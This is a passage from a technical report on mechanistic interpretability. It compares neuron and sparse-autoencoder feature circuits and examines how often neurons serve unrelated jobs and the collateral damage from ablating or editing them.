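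The count also favours features because an SAE's reconstruction error can enter a feature circuit as one unit, although it is a vector with 512 entries in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and they also tested circuits without the errors. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP blocks did limited harm, but removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

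Small feature circuits aren't dedicated to one behaviour either. In Pythia, the circuit for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" shared over 85 per cent of its features with the one for phrases like "The athlete that the managers like". Removing the first circuit would presumably also damage the second behaviour, although this is easy to predict because both depend on whether the subject is plural.

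### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to correct a biased classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier succeeded largely by detecting gender.

The SHIFT method finds the features that contribute to a profession classifier's decisions. A person judges which of these are irrelevant to the profession, and SHIFT sets those to zero. The person rejected 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased data, using activations from the altered model.

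Marks and colleagues couldn't apply SHIFT to neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. Instead, they used gender-balanced biographies to find the 55 or 43 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender, and set each one to its average value. This gave the neuron method an advantage, since SHIFT doesn't use balanced data. They also selected a second set of features in the same way.

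They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, treating "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Intervention | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
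|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
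| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Removing neurons helped somewhat in Pythia but made the Gemma classifier worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender are also useful for identifying the profession. If so, the loss of profession accuracy is collateral damage from removing neurons that serve both purposes.

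The table allows a partial check of the explanation given by Marks and colleagues. Because the four groups are equal in size, adding the profession and gender scores and subtracting 50 gives the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses. For Gemma, this was 99.6 per cent before the neurons were removed and 99.4 per cent afterwards. On female professors and male nurses, accuracy fell from 35.8 to 30.8 per cent. This fall fits the explanation, but the classifier still relied heavily on gender, so 43 coordinates may have been too few to remove the cue. It would be fairer to remove more neurons until the gender score fell as far as it did with features, and then compare the profession scores.

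SHIFT also had a side effect in Gemma, lowering accuracy on male professors and female nurses to 77.5 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent for the classifier trained on balanced data. Some drop is expected when a classifier loses a cue that always helped with these two groups, but not one this large. Retraining raised accuracy to 97.4 per cent, so the model still contained the information about professions and the old classifier was failing to use it.

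The task may also be too easy to reveal much about either kind of unit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing only the 10 features found right after the model looks up each token's vector gave Pythia 85.6 per cent accuracy, close to the 88.5 per cent from removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then training a new classifier on an early layer, gave 93.7 per cent without any SAE. The gender cue was mostly a short list of words, so separating a more abstract concept from related concepts would be a harder test of specificity.

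### MLP outputs and MLP activations

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of MLP unit, outputs and activations. Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs, which are the coordinates of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. MLP activations are the neurons as defined in this report. With the same ranking method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The reduction was similar in Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in which Marks and colleagues had found neurons so inefficient.

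A simple case shows how such a large difference can arise. Suppose a single neuron distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones. A circuit made of neuron activations then needs only one unit. The neuron's output vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, most of them nonzero. If these entries are like those of a random direction, and later layers read along that same direction, the strongest 12 per cent of entries carry half of the signal. A researcher working with MLP outputs would therefore need about 500 units to recover half of the neuron's effect.

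The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a neuron can stay near zero for singular subjects and respond only to plural ones. Training therefore tends to favour lining features up with neurons over lining them up with output coordinates, which are arbitrary.

This doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons, so the small circuits are evidence that some do. If number agreement were spread evenly over all the neurons in a layer, circuits of activations would be about as large, relative to the layer, as circuits of outputs. The test would be sharper with the control Zhou and colleagues used for image classifiers, a random rotation of the activations. One could then find a circuit among the rotated coordinates and measure how much larger it is than the original.

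### A better way to rank neurons

With integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features. They closed this gap with a different ranking method, RelP (relevance patching). RelP computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model that holds constant the number normalisation divides the residual stream by, the attention weights, and the factor by which Swish scales its input.

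RelP also halves the gradient where a gated neuron multiplies two quantities, because otherwise every path through the neuron would count twice. For example, if the quantities are 3 and 4, the activation is 12, but multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, a total of 24. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients took ten in these experiments.

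Circuits of about 200 neurons selected with RelP had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000, so such a circuit contains at most 0.04 per cent of them. The number of different neurons is probably lower, because a neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice. Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on the original model, so RelP's simplifications affect only which neurons it selects.

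The improvement from a new ranking method also means that the measured size of a circuit is an upper limit on the number of neurons a behaviour needs. A poor ranking includes neurons that do little and misses others that matter, which makes the behaviour look spread across more neurons than it is. The neuron counts that Marks and colleagues reported may have been too high for this reason too.

Comparing the number of neurons with the number of SAE features is reasonably fair when the SAE describes the MLP's output, because zeroing a neuron and removing one of these features each subtract one vector from the residual stream. But the same number of neurons and features can cause different amounts of collateral damage, which also depends on how often each unit is active and what else later layers use its vector for.

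### Steering an answer about state capitals

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to its capital. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on this answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, which they named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

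They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", some value changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capital of a different state.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had an especially strong influence. Its automatic description is the word "is" when the text concerns state capitals. Setting this neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions.

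This is strong evidence that a few neurons can control a step in the model's reasoning. The evidence is weaker for the groups, because a negative multiplier reverses a neuron's activation instead of removing it. A large reversal, like fixing the SAE feature at −20, can push the model into a state it rarely reaches on its own. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the other 234 may be harder to interpret.

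### What the same neurons do elsewhere

The neurons in a small circuit for one behaviour may also be used for others. If every behaviour used 200 neurons, Llama 3.1 8B could have at most about 2,300 behaviours without sharing neurons between them, and a model that writes in many languages and answers questions on most subjects surely has more. A circuit could even consist of one neuron that the whole model depends on, like those with super weights.

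In their study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand because these were always active and appeared for every dataset. The ranking method had selected them because they affected the answer, but it could not detect that they also affected everything else. An intervention on the unfiltered circuits would have included them.

Other neurons have more limited second uses. In a circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the neuron with the largest effect activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates negatively on plural subjects in English and, less consistently, positively on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Both plausibly belong to a system for grammatical number, but switching them off to disrupt English agreement might also affect the model's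 Russian or Portuguese.

The clearest example comes from a circuit for adding two numbers below 100. When one neuron's activation is negative, it contributes almost only to sums that end in 7, yet the automatic description of its negative activations is about years such as 2017 and 1797. Its positive activations contribute mainly to sums that end in 6, and their description mentions days of the week. The negative activations may promote a final 7 in both sums and years. The days of the week are harder to explain, although automatic descriptions are often unreliable.

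### Testing the bystanders

The agreement tests in both papers scored only the choice between two verb forms, so they didn't measure unrelated behaviour. In the SHIFT experiment, Marks and colleagues checked for side effects only on profession accuracy. When Arora and colleagues tested the single capital neuron, they tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city.

To test for collateral damage, researchers would find circuits of MLP neurons and of SAE features for the same behaviour, then remove enough units from each to lower completeness to the same level. They would then measure KL divergence on ordinary text and accuracy on other tasks, some close to the target behaviour, such as agreement in Spanish, and others far from it, such as arithmetic. They would also need matched random controls and the same kind of replacement value throughout.

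The bystander prompts must not call for the target behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with sparse neurons, one of which represents hunger. Setting that neuron to −5 times its activation made "eat" and "ate" much less probable in a story about a hungry character, and made "spin", "point" and "wonder" more probable. Probabilities must add up to one, so other words had to gain what "eat" and "ate" lost, and the increase for "spin" isn't evidence that the neuron has anything to do with spinning. A change in the probability of "spin" in a story without hungry characters would be collateral damage.

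The intervention should also cover every token. In the agreement tests, a circuit can include a neuron at the word "secretaries" but not at "cars". Deleting the neuron from the model removes it at both words and in all other text, so the circuit test can understate the damage from a permanent edit. The neuron's activations can help to choose the test texts, which for the addition neuron would include history articles with years ending in 7 and sentences about weekdays.

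Li and Subramani's experiment with six tasks, described earlier, comes closest to this design and suggests that sets of neurons can be fairly specific. But six tasks are too few to show most of what a neuron does. Researchers, including some at the interpretability company Goodfire, have examined neurons across much more varied text (see "How often one neuron does unrelated jobs").

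## How often one neuron does unrelated jobs

Removing a neuron damages unrelated abilities only if the model uses that neuron for unrelated things. To find out how common this is, researchers have examined samples of neurons across large amounts of text. In 2023 they could make sense of very few neurons. Work published in late 2026 found that most neurons have one main job, or add only one concept at a time. Removing some of these neurons would still cause collateral damage.

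### The low scores of 2023

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A person rated neurons and SAE features on how well a single explanation fitted their activations. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't think of any explanation. The median SAE feature scored 12.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which summarizes the same work for general readers, describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. If the model used the neuron for all four, zeroing it would harm the model's handling of all four. An OpenAI project from the same year found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

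These ratings measured how well people or models could explain the neurons, not how much damage removing them would do. A score of 0 could mean that a neuron has many jobs, or that it has one job the rater couldn't recognise. For example, a neuron that promotes the word "bridge" wherever it is likely to come next would be active in passages about dentistry, road building and card games. Those passages would look unrelated to a rater who hadn't checked which word the neuron promotes.

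### One main job for each sign

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence. He had started the OpenAI project and works at Goodfire. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In it, he counts neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron has a positive and a negative pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

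Zeroing a neuron removes both of its poles, so these percentages understate how many neurons have more than one job. For example, each pole of the addition neuron described earlier might count as having one job, but one promotes sums ending in 7 and the other promotes sums ending in 6. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have a different job at each. The problem is smaller for neurons that hardly use one of their poles.

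Although these percentages are small, pruning 1,000 randomly chosen neurons would remove 2,000 poles, including about 140 with two related jobs and 40 to 80 that nobody understands.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining overlap to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from its first job to related ones, and then from those to others. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who knew only about "iy" wouldn't think of testing "do it yourself" after removing the neuron. Removing a neuron can therefore cause damage that is hard to predict even when its jobs are related.

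He also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Almost no neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, for example.

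This differs from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where neurons represented several unrelated features when there were too few neurons. But the features in those networks were artificial and independent, so there were no broader concepts for a neuron to cover. With photographs, a network that has too few neurons can use one neuron for both sports cars and vans with little loss in performance. If language models do the same, editing a neuron in a small model should mostly damage concepts related to the target, and the damage should become narrower as models grow.

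Cammarata rejects an older example for a different reason. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they took this as evidence of superposition. He now reports that no later neuron extracts the car feature from that combination. If so, switching off one of those dog neurons wouldn't impair car recognition through this route, even though cars activate the neuron. Predicting collateral damage from what activates a neuron can therefore overestimate it.

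### Where one job ends

The 90 per cent figure depends on which activations you count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to subjects such as other voyages and steam engines. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Counting weak activations gives each neuron more jobs, though the jobs are usually related. When he looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

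Weak activations can account for most of what an ablation removes, because they are often much more common than strong ones. For example, suppose the Titanic neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a million, all in text about the Titanic, and an activation of 3 on one token in 50,000, all in text about other voyages. A billion tokens would contain 1,000 strong activations, totaling 10,000, and 20,000 weak ones, totaling 60,000. An auditor who ignored activations below half the maximum would find only the Titanic job, but six-sevenths of the total activation that zeroing removes would be in text about other voyages.

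An audit can also overcount a neuron's unrelated jobs if it uses only the text before each token. The auditing tool did this, so it missed that some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations predicted that "boat" would come next. Correcting such errors makes neurons look more specialized, but it doesn't reduce the damage from removing them. If the neuron helps to predict "boat" in a passage about fishing, zeroing it makes that prediction worse whether or not an auditor counts fishing as part of the same job.

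### Which activations the model needs

Ablation can test whether weak activations matter to a model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and zeroed the other 92.2 per cent. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2, that increase would raise perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8.

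Each token has its own set of strong neurons, so this doesn't mean that a developer could delete 92 per cent of the neurons. A neuron that is weak on most tokens may be essential on a few, and deleting it would remove its strong activations too.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This suggests that tests for damage from ablating a neuron should concentrate on text that produces these extreme values.

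Even so, a neuron could do many jobs within the two extremes, which together cover about 6 per cent of its activations. In the Titanic example, both the strong and the weak activations fall within the top 3 per cent. In the layer described earlier, each neuron served 100 rare features but was active on only about one token in 1,000. Rare activation lets features share a neuron with little interference, so sparse activations don't show that each neuron has one job.

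Tigges and colleagues tested more directly whether neurons do separate jobs. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. Some were polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters, which may be how the neuron acquired both modes. Removing this neuron to make a model forget Colorado might also affect how it handles weather reports, and a test on general text would be unlikely to reveal this.

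A job that accounts for little of a neuron's total effect can still be important in the text where it occurs. Suppose 98 per cent of a neuron's effect comes from mentions of Colorado and 2 per cent from mentions of tornadoes. If Colorado is mentioned 49 times as often, the neuron has the same average effect per mention of either, and removing it would harm an average sentence about tornadoes as much as one about Colorado.

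The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. A description that mentioned only Colorado would do well even if the neuron also responded to tornadoes, as long as few of the test passages were about tornadoes.

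In a harder test, the researchers ablated each neuron and measured how much of the damage they could repair with activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. The predicted activations repaired 73 per cent of what the best possible simulation of the neuron could repair. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could repair 0.08 of that, the predicted activations would repair about 0.06. The test used text on which the neurons were highly active.

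This result is encouraging because researchers can use a good description of a neuron to predict which text an ablation will harm. The missing 27 per cent could come from errors in the predicted strength of activations or from uses that the description left out. An accurate description can also list two unrelated jobs. Removing the neuron would still damage both, but the researcher would know to test both.

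### Larger models use more neurons per token

The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, including Goodfire's. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token goes through all the MLP neurons. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

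| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every model family, the number of neurons needed rose with model size, but their share of the model's neurons fell. In Gemma 3, that share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons.

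The number of neurons kept matters for explaining or controlling a whole prediction. The share kept is more informative about the side effects of removing one neuron, because it equals the fraction of tokens on which an average neuron is kept. Removing an average neuron from a larger model should therefore affect a smaller fraction of the text. But even there, an average neuron is kept on 21.5 per cent of tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a typical neuron having one job as narrow as responding to mentions of the Titanic. Either many neurons have broad jobs or several jobs, or the method keeps many activations that contribute very little.

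It probably does keep some unnecessary activations, because ranking neurons by the size of their activation ignores how much later layers use them. Arora and colleagues found that a better ranking can make circuits smaller. Setting the other activations to zero may also do more harm than setting them to their averages. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9 per cent is smaller in absolute terms and gives them less room for error, which would make them appear to need more neurons.

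inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's model has a shared expert that processes every token, and that Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If the shared expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same limit.

Routing can also make neurons look more selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons activated most strongly on just a few distinct tokens, but this held only among the tokens the router sent to them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of their apparent selectivity in these models came from the sorting of tokens. Goodfire's model might behave differently, since its routing depends much less on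 which token it is processing.

Collateral damage depends little on whether the neuron or the router produces the selectivity. A neuron in an expert can't directly affect tokens that the router doesn't send to that expert, so routing limits the damage from deleting the neuron. Retraining the router could remove that protection.

Both sparsity experiments zeroed a different set of neurons on every token and measured the overall loss. Neither permanently removed a chosen neuron and measured the effect on unrelated abilities. The labels behind Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate also need independent checking, which inneratom-ai plans to do in a second study.

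### Two concepts at once or on different inputs

Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons write to the residual stream, and tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron whose vector promoted both French and Python code would add both whenever it was active, even if the text contained only one of them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, which is good evidence that this kind of sharing is rare, at least where both concepts are strong enough to recognise.

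But a neuron can pass the test by adding only one concept each time and still serve unrelated purposes on different inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

A permanent edit would affect both uses of the neuron. If a developer zeroed it to stop the model from naming John the Ripper, the model would also lose some of its support for "John" when asked who wrote the Gospel. If the developer instead changed the neuron's output vector to promote "Hashcat", another password-cracking tool, the neuron would also promote "Hashcat" in answers about the Bible.

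Whether these edits would change the answer about the Gospel depends on how strongly other neurons support "John". A temporary intervention can avoid the problem with a switch, like those in ALOE and SCAN, that changes the neuron only when the prompt is about passwords. The switch must depend on more than the neuron's output, because that output is "John" in both cases.

One could reasonably describe the neuron as having one job, promoting "John", or two, helping with questions about software and about the Bible. The first description is more useful for choosing bystander tests because it suggests trying other people and things called John. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so someone relying on it could easily miss the connection.

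Shone and Dunlap also found that output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers can support the same concept in the same way. This may be one reason a model can lose a neuron and still give the right answer. It also means that one method of reading output vectors could help find bystanders throughout a model.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. To make a model name the wrong capital for Ireland, for example, one might have to alter neurons for Ireland, capital cities and Dublin. Each would be easy to interpret, but altering them could damage what the model knows about Irish history or other capitals. Neurons that are easy to interpret therefore don't guarantee that an edit will change only one fact, but they make it more likely that the damage will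 fall on facts a researcher could have thought to test.

### Damage to another meaning of the same word

A neuron can also seem polysemantic because unrelated concepts share a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines neurons that respond to both a financial bank and a river bank. Such a neuron may detect the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings, rather than store two unrelated concepts.

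The study compared MLP activations on pairs of sentences, using 407 words with two quite different meanings and nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In some pairs the same word had different meanings, and in others two different words had the same meaning. The researchers summarised the results as

R = (S(same word, different meaning) − S(different word, same meaning)) / (S(same word, same meaning) − S(different word, different meaning))

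Here S is the average similarity between the activations in a pair. A positive R means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. R was positive in every layer of every model tested. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as different meanings of a word produced more distinct activations. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

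Among neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word, counting only inputs that contained words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for shared words in GPT-2, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. Shared words clearly inflate measured polysemanticity, but these results don't establish that they account for most of it.

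Removing a neuron that detects a word can also cause collateral damage, even without superposition. For example, removing a detector for "bank" to erase what a model has learned about finance could also affect how it processes text about rivers. The "John" neuron is a similar case on the output side, since its two uses share a word.

Ait Hou and Hwa designed an ablation experiment that targets one meaning of a word and checks for damage to its other meaning. They scored each neuron by dividing the difference between its average activations on the two meanings by their pooled standard deviation. They called neurons that scored above 2 sense-selective, and active neurons that scored below 0.5 sense-blind. For example, a neuron that averaged 1.5 on financial banks and 0.5 on river banks, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.4, would score 2.5 and count as sense-selective. Fewer than 1 per cent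 of neurons in GPT-2 were sense-selective.

For 53 words in GPT-2, they then replaced the activations of 142 neurons from each group with their averages at the target word. The table shows the change in perplexity on sentences with each meaning.

| Neurons ablated | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
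| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for meaning B were clearly specific to it. Removing them raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with meaning B and by only 0.10 on sentences with meaning A. The evidence for meaning A is weak, because removing random neurons changed perplexity on its sentences by 0.64, more than the 0.55 change from removing the neurons selected for it.

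Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. They measured specificity as the difference between the changes in perplexity for the two meanings. Sense-blind neurons scored low mainly because removing them had little effect on either meaning, so the low score isn't evidence that removing them heavily damages both.

The difference between ablating sense-selective neurons and ablating the other groups may also be smaller in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution (measured by KL divergence) three to five times as much as ablating the other groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the distribution only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. The changes were tiny in absolute terms. The study altered neurons only at the target word,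 so deleting them throughout a text could have further effects.

Ait Hou and Hwa tried to use ROME to change what the model predicted for one meaning of a word while preserving the other. Their selectivity score was 0.519 with standard ROME, 0.540 when they edited only the output vectors of sense-selective neurons, and 0.512 when they edited only those of sense-blind neurons. The 0.021 gain from editing sense-selective neurons was small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).

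Restricting the edit should help, as the earlier example shows. One fact had the key (1, 1, 0) and another had (1, 0, 1), so both used the first neuron. If the keys belonged to two meanings of one word, the first neuron would be sense-blind, and editing only the second would leave the other meaning unchanged. In practice the gain may be small, either because real neurons rarely separate meanings so completely or because ROME already makes smaller changes to neurons that are active on much of the text.

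Using SAE features instead of neurons wouldn't necessarily avoid this damage. Depending on the layer and model, 18 to 36 per cent of the SAE features active on these words didn't distinguish their meanings, and an SAE with four times as many features did no better. One feature responded similarly to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on 47.5 per cent of inputs, but its automatic label described it in terms of adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale and didn't indicate this broader activity.

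### Text that the audits leave out

In Ait Hou and Hwa's experiment, the bystander is another meaning of the same word, which is as closely related as a bystander can be. The experiment can't show whether a neuron for "bank" also helps with something unrelated, such as Korean or arithmetic. Finding such uses requires varied text, and testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the texts it sampled.

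The post suggests further tests on text such as prompts with new patterns the model has to learn as it reads, random words, "glitch tokens" that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A neuron with one job in ordinary documents might have a second job in such text.

This would matter most to a developer who removes neurons from a model that people will use. If a neuron for hacking tools also helped the model recognise attempts to bypass its safeguards, deleting it could make the model less safe without visibly changing its performance on encyclopaedia articles. A developer could check by running the intact model on unusual texts, such as attempts to bypass its safeguards, recording where the neuron is strongly active, and comparing the model's responses with and without the neuron.
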